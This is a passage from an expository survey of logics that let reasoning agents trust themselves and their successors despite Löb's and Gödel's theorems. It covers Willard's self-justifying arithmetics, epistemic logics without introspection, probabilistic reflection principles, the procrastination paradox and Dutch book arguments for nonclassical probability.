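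Extra W's also let an agent approve successors. An agent that accepts nine W's in front of its goal can build one that accepts only eight. If the successor proves the statement with eight, that statement is provable, so the parent can add a ninth. All the agents use the same axioms, so none loses deductive power, but the line of successors ends after finitely many steps. Weaver extends it by replacing nine with an unspecified number κ, much as in parametric polymorphism. This brings back the worry that each agent might delegate to the next forever. Weaver told MIRI that he preferred Fallenstein's approach to the others available.

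### An arithmetic with an axiom for its own consistency

Dan Willard keeps classical logic and weakens arithmetic. Each of his systems has an axiom stating the system's own consistency, meaning that no proof of 0 = 1 exists from the other axioms together with this one. By Gödel's second theorem, adding such an axiom to PA produces an inconsistent system. *How the Law of Excluded Middle Pertains to the Second Incompleteness Theorem* (Willard 2020) describes weaker systems in which the axiom is true.

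These systems treat multiplication as a relation. They can express "z is the product of x and y" and prove the usual laws in this form, for example that if z is the product of x and y, it is also the product of y and x. They can prove that every two numbers have a sum, but not that every two numbers have a product.

The consistency axiom also covers only tableau proofs. To prove A by this method, we write ¬A at the root of a tree, then break ¬A and the axioms into their parts, splitting the branch in two for each "or". A branch closes when it contains both a sentence and its negation, and the proof is complete when every branch has closed. There is no modus ponens, so a proof cannot use an earlier result as a lemma. Tableau proofs yield the same theorems as ordinary proofs from the same axioms, but can be much longer.

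The first restriction is needed because multiplication makes numbers grow much faster than addition does. Starting from 2, n doublings give 2ⁿ⁺¹, which has n + 2 binary digits, while n squarings give 2^(2ⁿ), which has more than 2ⁿ. With multiplication, a short proof can therefore establish the existence of a number long enough to encode that proof. Gödel's self-referential argument needs such numbers, and those reached by addition alone are too short.

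The systems are strong in other respects. For each universal statement A, which says that every number passes some finite check, Willard can include the axiom "if PA proves A, then A". A dam program using such a system could accept a PA-based helper's claim that the river will never overflow its banks. The system also proves PA consistent, which PA can't do. But the designer has to supply these axioms, and Willard's proof that the resulting system is consistent assumes that PA's axioms are true.

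The systems can also trust themselves to some extent. Willard's *On the Significance of Self-Justifying Axiom Systems* (2013) describes one that proves, for every statement of the form "some number passes this finite check", that the statement is true if the system proves it. Proofs here are tableaux that may also use simple lemmas. "A simulation of the next month exists in which the river stays within its banks" has this form. If Safe is that statement, the program can prove □Safe → Safe for a copy of itself without first proving Safe. Löb's theorem rules this out for PA, so one of the theorem's assumptions must fail here, probably distribution. When B and B → C have short proofs, C has a tableau proof too, but it may be so long that the system can't show that it exists.

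Self-trust is weaker for universal statements, such as "the river will never overflow". If the system can show that it proves "for every n, A(n)", it can infer A(n) only for numbers n whose squares exist. Every ordinary number has a square, but the system cannot prove this.

The main loss is theorems asserting that very large numbers exist. Goodstein's theorem is one example, since it says that every Goodstein sequence has a last step, however remote. Practical calculation suffers less. Willard's systems can prove that floating-point multiplication, which rounds its results, always gives an answer. They can prove the same of exact multiplication if the product is given as two numbers, each containing half of its digits.

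### Excluded middle and the length of proofs

Every instance of excluded middle, φ ∨ ¬φ, has a tableau proof. Willard (2020) showed that adding these instances as axioms that a tableau can use at any point nevertheless makes the system inconsistent, provided that the "I am consistent" axiom covers the new proofs and the system proves the usual laws of addition and multiplication.

The reason is that the change makes proofs shorter. Suppose we have short proofs of φ and of φ → ψ and want to prove ψ. We write ¬ψ at the root and φ ∨ ¬φ below it, then split the tree in two. We attach the proof of φ → ψ to the branch with φ, and the proof of φ to the branch with ¬φ. Both branches close, which gives a proof of ψ only slightly longer than the two original proofs together. With excluded middle, we can therefore use modus ponens again, and so we can use lemmas.

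Lemmas let a proof reach very large numbers quickly, even without multiplication. Let Gᵢ multiply a number by 2^(2^i). Applying Gᵢ twice is the same as applying Gᵢ₊₁ once, so once we have shown that Gᵢ gives a result for every number, a few more lines show the same for Gᵢ₊₁. After about n such lemmas, we know that 2^(2ⁿ) exists. The system can again reach numbers long enough to encode the proofs that introduce them, so Gödel's argument applies.

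Willard finds that excluded middle is harmless as an axiom for statements that need only a bounded search, and fatal for statements of the form "for every x there is a y". He conjectures that it is also harmless for universal statements, whose complexity lies between the two.

The result shows that the consistency axiom is sensitive to the format of the proofs it describes. It isn't an argument against excluded middle, since the logic is classical throughout. Both methods prove the same theorems, so if the original system is consistent, its axioms yield no contradiction by the extended method either. But the system can't prove that the extended method yields no contradiction. The dam program's trust therefore wouldn't cover a helper that uses lemmas freely, as mathematicians do.

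Some of Willard's other systems do prove that ordinary proofs with modus ponens never lead to a contradiction, but they can't prove that every number has a successor. *The Provability of Consistency* (Artemov, 2019) leaves PA unchanged and proves its consistency one instance at a time.

### Knowledge without introspection

Ahrenbach weakens the rules for knowledge and belief. Let K(A) mean that the agent knows A, and B(A) that it believes A. Standard logics for these notions combine distribution and necessitation with some of the following axioms:

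- Truth: K(A) → A.
- Consistency: the agent does not believe both A and ¬A.
- Positive introspection: K(A) → K(K(A)), or the same for B.
- Negative introspection: ¬K(A) → K(¬K(A)), or the same for B.

S5, the usual logic of knowledge, has the truth axiom and both positive and negative introspection. S4 lacks negative introspection. KD45, the usual logic of belief, has both kinds of introspection but replaces the truth axiom with consistency.

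Suppose the agent can consider a sentence L equivalent to "if I know L, then A". Positive introspection is then the last assumption required for Löb's theorem. S4 and S5 have an axiom that whatever the agent knows is true, so by the theorem every sentence is provable. In KD45, the agent believes that it doesn't believe 0 = 1, so it believes "if I believe 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". By Löb's theorem, it then believes 0 = 1, which contradicts the consistency axiom.

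These logics are consistent without the extra sentence, so Ahrenbach goes too far in concluding that they are unsound. All the axioms above hold in a model with a single possible situation, where K(A) and B(A) always have the same truth value as A. If A is 0 = 1, L would have to be equivalent to its own negation, so the model contains no such sentence. Such a sentence also cannot be built in the language of these logics.

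Ahrenbach expects this reply and answers that people understand sentences such as "if I know this sentence is true, then 1 + 1 = 2", so a logic for humanlike agents must include them. He also points out that the definition of common knowledge refers to itself, since C holds if A is true and everyone knows C. This second argument is weaker because that kind of self-reference is harmless. In the model with one situation, C can have the same truth value as A.

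A better argument comes from a theorem of William Reinhardt, which *A Dichotomy in Machine Knowledge* (2011) proves in a simplified form. A machine that knows arithmetic cannot know both its own code and that everything it knows is true. If it knows its code, it can replace "I know A" with "this program outputs A". That is a statement of arithmetic, so the diagonal lemma applies to it. If a program can read its own code, then, a designer can't prevent self-reference just by leaving it out of the logic of knowledge.

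Ahrenbach's two replacement logics drop both kinds of introspection, for knowledge and for belief. They keep the principles that what an agent knows is true, that its beliefs are consistent, and that it believes what it knows. Each adds a weak link from belief to knowledge. In the first logic, an agent that believes A does not believe that it fails to know A. In the second, an agent that believes A does not know that it fails to know A.

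An agent using either logic can know something without knowing that it knows it, believe something without believing that it does, and be ignorant of something without knowing that it is. This mostly affects what the agent learns from the world. If the dam program learns the water level from a gauge, it can't conclude from the logic alone that it knows that it knows the level. If the logic itself proves something, the agent still knows it, knows that it knows it, and so on, by necessitation.

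Giving up introspection is not enough, however. Richard Montague proved in 1963 that, once self-reference is available, truth and necessitation are inconsistent even without introspection. *A genuinely untyped solution to the knower paradoxes* (Gorbow 2023) restates the theorem. Let D be a sentence equivalent to ¬K(D). If the agent knows D, then D is true, so the agent doesn't know D. Therefore the agent doesn't know D. Since D is equivalent to this conclusion, we have proved D, and by necessitation the agent knows D, which is a contradiction.

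Both of Ahrenbach's logics keep truth and necessitation, so adding the sentence "agent i does not know this proposition" makes them inconsistent. His paper uses the belief version, "agent i does not believe this proposition", as an example of a sentence that reflective agents should handle. The logics avoid the usual proof of Löb's theorem, but like S5, they are consistent only because they contain no such sentence about knowledge.

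| Logic | Truth or consistency | Positive introspection | Negative introspection | Consistent with self-reference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S5, for knowledge | Truth | Yes | Yes | No |
| S4, for knowledge | Truth | Yes | No | No |
| KD45, for belief | Consistency | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ahrenbach's rules for knowledge | Truth | No | No | No |
| Ahrenbach's rules for belief, taken alone | Consistency | No | No | Yes |

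The last row holds because Gorbow constructs a consistent system, KT, with a predicate that obeys distribution, consistency and necessitation even for self-referential sentences. KT also has a form of the truth axiom, K(A) → True("A"). This is safe because KT lacks the full T-schema: it allows A to be inferred once True("A") is proved, but it does not include the conditional True("A") → A for every sentence. The argument about D therefore reaches "if the agent knows D, then D is true" but can't go from there to D. Weaver's system similarly avoids its liar paradox by having no axiom that leads from W(A) to A.

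The other option is to keep the general principle that whatever the agent knows is true, but give up the agent's knowledge of that principle. *Strengthening Consistency Results in Modal Logic* (2023) shows that this restores consistency in one version of the paradox. *The Rule of Global Necessitation* (2012) compares the agent to a mathematician who accepts that whatever she knows is true but, with Gödel's second theorem in mind, denies that she can know this mathematically. Such an agent is in the same position as the dam program.

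The designer of an agent that knows things only by proving them has fewer options than Ahrenbach's logics offer. If "know" means "prove in PA", positive introspection is a theorem, because PA can check its own proofs, so the designer can't remove it by choosing a different logic of knowledge. The designer has more freedom if the agent's beliefs come partly from sensors or estimates, although introspection also causes trouble when beliefs are probabilities.

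## Replacing truth with probability

The liar sentence defeats a truth predicate because both values, true and false, are wrong for it. Probabilities offer values in between. In 2013 Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász used this idea in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*, which grew out of a MIRI workshop. They kept classical logic and showed that a language can contain a function for the probabilities of its own sentences, as long as the function need not be exact. According to an excerpt in MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper*, they did not settle for truth-value gaps because theories with gaps have no predicate for testing whether a sentence is a gap and no limit on how many sentences are gaps.

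### Coherent probabilities

We start with a consistent theory T, such as PA or ZFC, whose language can express fractions. We add a symbol Pr to the language, so that Pr("A") is a term for a number and Pr("0 = 1") < 1/2 is a sentence. Let P be a function that assigns a number to every sentence of the enlarged language. P(A) is the probability that the agent gives A, and Pr("A") is the term in the agent's language meant to stand for that probability. The difference is like that between "PA proves A" and □A. Nothing so far ensures that Pr describes P correctly.

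P is coherent if it meets three conditions:

- No sentence has a probability below 0.
- Every theorem of T has probability 1.
- If T proves that A and B are not both true, then P(A ∨ B) = P(A) + P(B).

The other familiar laws follow. For example, contradictions have probability 0, and sentences that T proves equivalent have the same probability.

A coherent assignment P can also be seen as uncertainty about which complete description of the world is correct. Suppose we go through all the sentences in some order and decide each one at random, adding A with the probability it has given the sentences already chosen, and otherwise adding ¬A. The result is a complete, consistent theory that contains A with probability P(A).

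Coherence is a high standard, because a coherent agent can be uncertain only about sentences that its theory neither proves nor refutes. PA proves what the trillionth digit of π is, so a coherent agent that uses PA is certain of that digit even if it has never calculated it.

### The reflection principle

The obvious way to make Pr describe P is to require that if P(A) = p, then P(Pr("A") = p) = 1. This fails for the sentence λ, for which T proves

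λ ↔ Pr("λ") < 1/2.

If an agent knew its exact probability for λ, it would know whether that probability was below one half, and therefore whether λ was true. P(λ) would then have to be 1 if it was below one half, and 0 if it was not.

Christiano and colleagues therefore weakened the requirement to open intervals. Their reflection principle states that, for every sentence A and all fractions a and b,

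if a < P(A) < b, then P(a < Pr("A") < b) = 1.

The agent can thus locate its own probabilities to within an arbitrarily small margin of error. Since a and b may lie outside the range from 0 to 1, the principle also covers sentences with probability 0 or 1. Conversely, if P(a ≤ Pr("A") ≤ b) > 0, then a ≤ P(A) ≤ b. If P(A) were greater than b, for instance, the agent would be certain that Pr("A") was too.

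The principle leaves only one possible value for λ.

| If P(λ) is | The agent is certain that | So P(λ) must be |
|---|---|---|
| below 1/2 | Pr("λ") < 1/2, which makes λ true | 1 |
| above 1/2 | Pr("λ") > 1/2, which makes λ false | 0 |
| exactly 1/2 | Pr("λ") is as close to 1/2 as we like | any value from 0 to 1 |

Only the last row is consistent, so P(λ) = 1/2. The agent is certain that its probability for λ lies between 0.499 and 0.501, and the same holds for any narrower interval around 1/2. But "Pr("λ") < 1/2" is equivalent to λ, so it also has probability 1/2. The agent therefore assigns a probability of at most 1/2 to the correct statement, Pr("λ") = 1/2.

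Yudkowsky (2013), in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, illustrates the same effect with the sentence "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%". The agent assigns the sentence a probability of 30%, and thinks there is a 30% chance that this probability is very slightly below 30%.

### Infinitesimal errors

No ordinary number is below one half yet closer to it than every fraction. The agent's uncertainty about λ therefore makes sense only if the agent treats structures with infinitesimals as possible. Infinitesimals are numbers that differ from 0 by less than 1/n for every ordinary n. A sentence discussed in the comments on Yudkowsky's post shows that the agent is in effect certain that it lives in such a structure. Let Z be equivalent to Pr("Z") = 0. If P(Z) were positive, the agent would be certain that Pr("Z") was positive and so that Z was false, which would make P(Z) equal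 to 0. Hence P(Z) = 0, and the agent is certain that Pr("Z") is not 0. For each n, it is also certain that Pr("Z") is within 1/n of 0.

The agent is therefore certain that, for some n, Pr("Z") is more than 1/n away from 0, yet for each particular n it assigns probability 0 to this claim. *How to Express Self-Referential Probability* (Campbell-Moore, 2015) points out that the construction badly violates the Gaifman condition. The condition requires the probability of "for some n, A(n)" to be the limit of the probabilities of A(0), A(0) ∨ A(1), A(0) ∨ A(1) ∨ A(2), and so on.

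A commenter on *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* objected that its reflection principle was weaker than a two-way correspondence between P and Pr. One of the paper's authors replied that the limitation was modest, since programmers don't rely on exact comparisons between floating-point numbers either.

The comparison works as long as the agent doesn't divide one infinitesimal by another, but a decision may require that division. Another commenter gave an example in which action A yields 10 if a sentence G is false and nothing if it is true, while action B always yields 5. G is equivalent to Pr("G") < 0.1, so P(G) = 0.1, and A should be worth 9. But the agent may go wrong if it evaluates A using the probability of G given that it does A, which is Pr("G and A") divided by Pr("A"). If the agent is certain that it won't do A, both numbers may be infinitesimal, and the reflection principle doesn't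 constrain their ratio. The ratio may be more than one half, which makes A seem worth less than 5. The agent then does B, which confirms its certainty that it wouldn't do A.

Self-referential sentences also prevent the agent from ever resolving all its uncertainty. Take any sentence A with positive probability, and let p be a fraction close to P(A)/2. Let A′ be equivalent to "A, and Pr("A′") < p". The reasoning in the table then gives P(A′) = p, so A′ splits A into two parts of about equal probability. Even after learning A, the agent gives A′ a probability of about one half. We can repeat this splitting as often as we like, so no complete description of the world has positive probability.

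### Existence without an algorithm

Christiano and colleagues used a fixed-point argument to prove that some coherent P satisfies the principle for all sentences at once. This isn't obvious, since self-referential sentences can also refer to one another.

1. Consider the set of all coherent assignments. It is convex, meaning that any weighted average of two coherent assignments is coherent. It is also compact, which here means roughly that the assignments cannot escape from the set by a limiting process.
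2. For each assignment P, list all the correct statements of the form a < Pr("A") < b, where a < P(A) < b. Let f(P) be the set of coherent assignments that give all these statements probability 1.
3. f(P) is never empty. T says nothing about Pr, so T has a model in which Pr is interpreted as P itself. We can put all the probability on that model.
4. f(P) is convex, because if two assignments give a statement probability 1, so does any average of them.
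5. f has no sudden gaps. Suppose a sequence of assignments Pₙ approaches P, that each Qₙ is in f(Pₙ), and that the Qₙ approach Q. If a < P(A) < b, then a < Pₙ(A) < b from some point on. From there on, Qₙ gives the statement a < Pr("A") < b probability 1, and so does Q. Hence Q is in f(P).
6. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, in a version for infinite-dimensional spaces, states that under these conditions some P belongs to f(P). This P gives probability 1 to all the correct interval statements about itself.

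The intervals in step 5 must be open, because P(A) could lie in a closed interval when none of the Pₙ(A) did. The table for λ shows a simple case of the theorem. As P(λ) increases from 0 to 1, the required value drops from 1 to 0, and when P(λ) is one half it may be anything in between. The graph of the required value against P(λ) must cross the diagonal, where the two are equal.

The same argument covers theories whose induction principle applies to sentences containing Pr. Induction holds for every property of the ordinary numbers, so it still holds when we interpret Pr as P in step 3. The agent can therefore add Pr without losing the kind of induction that PKF loses.

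The theorem gives no way to find P, and no program could calculate it. No program can even give every theorem of PA a value above one half and every sentence that PA refutes a value below one half. Suppose one did, and let D be equivalent to "the program gives D a value of at most one half". PA can check the program's calculation for D. If the value is at most one half, PA proves D, so the value should have been above one half. If the value is above one half, PA refutes D, so it should have been below. Even a rough approximation to a coherent P is therefore uncomputable. Logical inductors avoid this problem by becoming coherent only in the limit.

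When Yudkowsky announced the result, nobody had shown whether it removed the Löbian obstacle. He wanted a computable version of the theory and a demonstration with a self-modifying agent before concluding that it did.

### Outer and inner reflection

The dam program might delegate decisions to a copy that opens a gate whenever it considers the opening safe enough. The program can't list all the copy's judgements in advance, so it needs general beliefs about Pr. But the reflection principle describes P from outside. It guarantees that the agent is right about each of its probabilities, within any margin, but not that the agent believes it is right about all of them.

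We can call the principle above outer reflection. Inner reflection is the corresponding sentence in the agent's own language:

for all A, a and b, if a < Pr("A") < b, then Pr("a < Pr("A") < b") = 1.

Let C be the sentence stating that Pr is coherent and inner reflection holds. If a coherent P satisfies outer reflection, then P(C) = 0. To prove this, let G be a sentence equivalent to Pr("G") < 1.

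1. Suppose P(G) < 1. By outer reflection, the agent is certain that Pr("G") < 1, which is equivalent to G, so P(G) = 1. This contradicts the assumption, so P(G) = 1 in any case.
2. The agent is therefore certain that Pr("G") < 1.
3. Now assume C, and suppose that Pr("G") < 1. By inner reflection, Pr gives the sentence Pr("G") < 1 the value 1. Since Pr is coherent and G is equivalent to that sentence, Pr("G") = 1, a contradiction. So C implies that Pr("G") is not below 1.
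4. By line 2, the agent gives that consequence of C probability 0, so P(C) = 0.

Line 2 is already a mistake, because the agent's probability for G is exactly 1 but the agent is certain that it is less than 1. The error is infinitesimal, but it makes the agent reject a true general statement about itself. The agent also cannot learn C from experience, because its probability for C is 0 and conditioning on evidence never makes a probability of 0 positive.

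An agent can have outer reflection and be confident in its own coherence, because the existence proof still works if we consider only assignments that are certain that Pr is coherent. An agent can also be certain of C if we give up outer reflection. We can build such an agent by taking an assignment Q that satisfies outer reflection, interpreting Pr as Q, and letting P give probability 1 to every sentence that is then true. P is certain of inner reflection because Q has that property, but P and Q are different functions, so P's beliefs about Pr are about Q rather than about itself.

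A natural compromise is to allow some error in the inner principle as well. For a fixed positive ε, consider the sentence

if a < Pr("A") < b, then Pr("a − ε < Pr("A") < b + ε") > 1 − ε.

Every instance of this has probability 1. If one did not, there would be a positive probability that its first half was true and its second half false. The first half would then have positive probability, so a ≤ P(A) ≤ b by the converse of outer reflection, and P(A) would lie strictly between a − ε and b + ε. By outer reflection, the agent would be certain that Pr("A") lies strictly between the same bounds. By outer reflection again, it would be certain that Pr assigns that statement a value above 1 − ε, so the second half could not be false with positive probability.

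An agent that has to judge a copy needs the general version, in which one sentence covers all A, a and b. That version seems impossible when ε is small. The suggested counterexample is a more elaborate liar sentence, built from a function that moves every point by at least some fixed distance and so has no approximate fixed point. The people who discussed it did not check the details. They also considered letting ε depend on A, but found no good rule for choosing it.

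### Why the button stays unpressed

The agents in the classical procrastination paradox reason in a series of theories, each of which proves the next one sound. In the probabilistic version, all the agents can share one assignment P. Suppose agent n presses the button unless it gives a probability of at least 0.9 to some later agent pressing it:

Press(n) ↔ Pr("for some k > n, Press(k)") < 0.9.

Let Later(n) be the sentence "for some k > n, Press(k)", and suppose P(Later(n)) < 0.9. A press after step n + 1 is also a press after step n, so P(Later(n + 1)) < 0.9 too. By outer reflection, the agent is certain that Pr("Later(n + 1)") < 0.9, and so is certain that agent n + 1 presses the button. But then P(Later(n)) = 1, which contradicts the assumption. Every agent therefore assigns a probability of at least 0.9 to a later press, and none presses the button.

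If these probabilities are above 0.9, each agent is also certain that agent 1 won't press, that agent 2 won't, and so on through the ordinary numbers, yet it still believes that someone probably will press. This violates the Gaifman condition in the same way as with Z, but now the violation affects what the agents do.

Participants in the discussion in *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* disagreed about whether this matters. One found the paradox hard to take seriously, since many methods of reasoning fail on infinite decision problems and real agents are unlikely to face them. Another answered that people see at once that the only way to get the button pressed is to press it now, so a theory that misses this does not capture how people reason about such cases. The discussion also suggests restricting utility functions so that sufficiently late actions make little difference,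 much like the restriction that helps classical agents. This would not remove the Gaifman violation, because Z involves no goals.

### Axioms for self-applied probability

Christiano and colleagues described a single assignment from outside. Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb (2024), in *Axioms for Type-Free Subjective Probability*, instead wrote down axioms with which an agent could reason about its own probabilities. They started from the axioms for ordinary probability that Andrei Kolmogorov published in 1933 and kept as much of them as they could when Pr may apply to sentences containing Pr. The logic is classical. Their system RKf, for "Reflexive Kolmogorov Finite", contains the following principles:

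- A theory of fractions that includes PA, with induction for sentences containing Pr.
- Every probability is a single number between 0 and 1.
- If A does not contain Pr, then Pr("A") = 1 if and only if A.
- Pr("¬A") = 1 − Pr("A").
- Pr("A ∨ B") = Pr("A") + Pr("B") − Pr("A ∧ B"), and A ∨ B is at least as probable as A and as B.
- Necessitation: once the system has proved A, it may infer Pr("A") = 1.

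The third principle makes every purely mathematical sentence either certain or certainly false, so RKf describes a reasoner with no uncertainty about mathematics. A designer can add facts about the world as premises but not as axioms, because necessitation would make the agent certain of any axiom.

RKf has no general principle that whatever has probability 1 is true. Together with necessitation, that principle would bring back Montague's contradiction. Cieśliński and colleagues think the omission is reasonable for probability, since one can be certain of something and still be wrong, though it would be odd for truth.

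In exchange, RKf is safe, in that all its theorems are true of the ordinary numbers under a suitable interpretation of Pr, and it proves no mathematics beyond that of the theory of fractions it starts from. However, the interpretation used to show this gives every sentence, including the liar-like ones, a probability of 0 or 1. RKf therefore does not require uncertainty about λ, whereas the reflection principle does.

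#### Introspection

Positive introspection for probability 1 is the principle

Pr("A") = 1 → Pr("Pr("A") = 1") = 1.

Adding it to RKf as an axiom produces a contradiction. Let M be equivalent to "Pr("M") is not 1".

1. RKf proves that if Pr("M") = 1, then ¬M. By necessitation this conditional has probability 1, so if "Pr("M") = 1" has probability 1, then so does ¬M.
2. By positive introspection, if Pr("M") = 1, then "Pr("M") = 1" has probability 1. By line 1, ¬M then has probability 1 and M has probability 0. This is impossible, so Pr("M") is not 1.
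3. Line 2 proves M. By necessitation, Pr("M") = 1, which contradicts line 2.

The last step applies necessitation to a conclusion that depends on introspection, and this is allowed only if introspection is an axiom. The argument therefore doesn't rule out an agent whose probabilities happen to satisfy introspection, provided the agent isn't certain that they do. Negative introspection, by which an agent always knows when one of its probabilities is below 1, fails in a similar way.

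#### Confidence in one's own proofs

Certainty is a weaker demand than truth, and RKf lets an agent infer Pr("A") = 1 each time it proves a sentence A. But no consistent system S that extends RKf proves the general statement that every theorem of S has probability 1. Cieśliński and colleagues show this with a self-referential sentence, but the sentence 0 = 1 is enough. S proves that 0 = 1 has probability 0. If S also proved that all its theorems had probability 1, it would prove that 0 = 1 is not one of them. It would therefore prove its own consistency, which is impossible by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

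Lowering the standard doesn't help, because the same argument excludes "every theorem of S has a probability above one half" and even "every theorem of S has a probability above 0". The dam program therefore cannot have a general rule for concluding from its helper's proof of Safe that Safe is at all likely.

Cieśliński and colleagues left open whether S could prove a conditional version, in which A has probability 1 given that S proves A, whenever "S proves A" has a positive probability. It cannot, as taking A to be 0 = 1 again shows. Since 0 = 1 has probability 0, its probability given anything else is also 0. S would therefore have to prove that "S proves 0 = 1" has probability 0. That sentence is purely arithmetical, so by the third principle of RKf, S would prove that it does not prove 0 = 1.

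#### Deferring to one's own opinion

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed that a rational person should defer to their future opinions. If you learned that tomorrow you would give A probability a, you should give it probability a today. Critics pointed out exceptions, such as a drug that will make you confident that you can fly. The version in which both opinions are held at the same time looked uncontroversial:

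if Pr("Pr("A") = a") > 0, then the probability of A given that Pr("A") = a is a.

This too is inconsistent with RKf. Let G again be equivalent to Pr("G") < 1. If "Pr("G") = 1" had a positive probability, the principle would give G a probability of 1 conditional on it. But "Pr("G") = 1" implies ¬G, so that conditional probability is 0. Hence "Pr("G") = 1" has probability 0. Since it is equivalent to ¬G, ¬G also has probability 0, so Pr("G") = 1. By necessitation, "Pr("G") = 1" then has probability 1, which is a contradiction.

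The problem also affects van Fraassen's original principle. Suppose the dam program defers to the probabilities it will have next week, and those are in fact the same as its present ones. Cieśliński and colleagues show that the program must still allow some chance that they differ, even when no new evidence is going to arrive.

#### Infinitely many cases

RKf deals only with finite combinations of sentences. The stronger system RKσ, based on the real numbers, adds countable additivity, which is the Gaifman condition stated as an axiom about Pr. This looks like the right fix for procrastination, because an agent could no longer expect someone to press the button while, for every n, giving probability 0 to a press by any of the first n agents.

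RKσ is consistent and proves no false mathematics, but it is omega-inconsistent. The proof adapts an argument that Vann McGee used for theories of truth. Let B₀ be a sentence γ, let B₁ be "B₀ has probability 1", let B₂ be "B₁ has probability 1", and so on. By the diagonal lemma, we can choose γ so that it is equivalent to

for some n, Bₙ does not have probability 1.

1. Suppose γ is false. Then every Bₙ has probability 1, including γ itself, which is B₀.
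2. Each of the sentences B₁, B₂, B₃ and so on then has probability 1. By countable additivity, so does the statement that they are all true.
3. That statement is equivalent to ¬γ, so γ and ¬γ both have probability 1. This is impossible, so RKσ proves γ.
4. By necessitation, RKσ proves that γ has probability 1, which is B₁. By necessitation again, it proves B₂, then B₃, and so on.

For each particular n, RKσ therefore proves that Bₙ has probability 1, but it also proves that some Bₙ does not have probability 1. The agent's theorems follow this pattern because of the axiom that forbids it in the agent's probabilities.

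RKσ proves more arithmetic than RKf and is at least as strong as PA with a truth predicate for each finite level. Cieśliński and colleagues still reject it because it is omega-inconsistent, which they consider "almost as bad as full inconsistency". That seems right for an agent that has to wait for things to happen, since its theory may prove that an event will happen and also prove, for each step, that it won't happen then.

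### Ranges and revisions

Campbell-Moore argues against avoiding all these problems by banning sentences about their own probabilities. In one example, Smith, a candidate for prime minister, says during the campaign that nothing the eventual winner says that day deserves much confidence. If Smith wins, this ordinary remark turns out to have been about itself. Campbell-Moore's proposal extends Kripke's construction to probability. It uses a set of possible worlds with ordinary probabilities over them, and adds sentences about truth and probability in stages. Some sentences then get only a range of probabilities, which for a liar-like sentence may be the whole range from 0 to 1. Introspection becomes consistent if its condition includes a truth predicate: if it is true that Pr("A") ≥ a, then "Pr("A") ≥ a" has probability 1. A liar-like sentence causes no contradiction because the claims about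 its probability that would lead to one never become true. The semantics can also satisfy a suitable form of the Gaifman condition. But Campbell-Moore's axioms capture the semantics completely only with a rule that has infinitely many premises, which no program can apply.

Revision theories start with a guess about which sentences are true and use the T-schema to get each new guess from the last. The sentence True("0 = 0") soon settles, while the liar sentence keeps switching between true and false. In *Probability for the Revision Theory of Truth*, Campbell-Moore, Horsten and Leitgeb (2019) turn this sequence of guesses into probabilities that reflect how often each sentence is true. A liar sentence that is true at every other stage would get one half, the same value that the reflection principle gives λ, but here the number measures the sentence's instability instead of an agent's uncertainty.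 Leitgeb had earlier developed a revision semantics for probability itself, and Campbell-Moore notes that its final stage violates the Gaifman condition, as does the assignment of Christiano and colleagues.

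## Betting losses and logical induction

An agent can give the liar sentence a probability of one half without contradicting itself, but that does not protect it from an opponent who bets against it. The classical standard of protection comes from Dutch book arguments, which conclude, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* explains, that an agent's credences, or degrees of belief, should satisfy the axioms of probability. Its credences in A and ¬A should therefore add up to 1. That requirement assumes that exactly one of two bets, one on A and one on ¬A, will pay, and an agent whose logic allows gluts or gaps has no reason to assume this.

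### Bets on gluts and gaps

Suppose an agent has credence 0.7 in A and also 0.7 in ¬A, so it will pay 70 cents for a ticket on either one that pays $1 if that sentence is true. A bookmaker sells it both tickets for $1.40. If exactly one ticket must pay, the agent gets $1 back and loses 40 cents either way. But if A may be a glut (both true and false), and a glut pays both tickets, the agent may get $2 back and gain 60 cents, so the bookmaker's profit is no longer certain.

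No cleverer set of bets restores it. We can write each possibility as a pair of payments on A and ¬A: (1, 0) if A is only true, (0, 1) if it is only false, and (1, 1) if it is a glut. The agent's prices are a weighted average of these pairs:

(0.7, 0.7) = 0.3 × (1, 0) + 0.3 × (0, 1) + 0.4 × (1, 1).

With the same weights, the agent's winnings from any set of bets average to zero, so the bets can't lose money in all three cases. Conversely, a bookmaker can build a Dutch book against any prices that are not such an average. Without the glut, the averages of (1, 0) and (0, 1) all lie on the line where the two prices add up to 1. The point (0.7, 0.7) lies above that line, so the bookmaker sells both tickets. If it lay below, the bookmaker would buy both.

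Paris (2001), in *A note on the Dutch Book method*, gave a general proof of the Dutch book theorem and applied it to modal, intuitionistic and paraconsistent logics. Bradley (2017), in *Nonclassical Probability and Convex Hulls*, explains that the method carries over so easily because the argument only requires credences to lie "in between" the possible truth values. That step depends on how much a bet pays under each truth value, but not on how the truth values are structured.

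| If A is neither simply true nor simply false | Safe prices for A and ¬A | An agent with 0.7 and 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| (this cannot happen) | add up to exactly 1 | loses 40 cents |
| both tickets pay | add up to at least 1 | is safe |
| neither ticket pays | add up to at most 1 | loses at least 40 cents |
| each ticket pays half | add up to exactly 1 | loses 40 cents |

The last three rows are compatible with the same truth tables, so the tables alone don't determine which credences are safe. *The laws of non-bivalent probability* (2006) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for avoiding Dutch books when sentences may be neither true nor false. *Probabilities with Gaps and Gluts* (Klein, Majer and Rafiee Rad, 2021) allows both gaps and gluts, and gives axioms for an agent with separate beliefs about the truth and the falsity of a sentence. If the tickets on A and ¬A both pay when A is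 a glut and neither pays when A is a gap, every pair of prices between 0 and 1 is safe, so betting no longer constrains how the two prices are related.

Much of ordinary probability survives. Williams (2013), in *Probability and nonclassical logic*, traces the familiar rule that classical tautologies have probability 1 to a connection between probability theory and classical logic. Paris's generalised laws replace classical entailment with the agent's own. They apply when every ticket pays all or nothing and "and" and "or" affect the payments in the usual way. If A entails B, then B must cost at least as much as A, and

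P(A ∨ B) + P(A ∧ B) = P(A) + P(B).

In the example with gluts, a bet on A ∨ ¬A always pays a dollar, so it costs a dollar. A bet on A ∧ ¬A then costs 0.7 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.4 dollars, which equals the weight on the glut in the average above.

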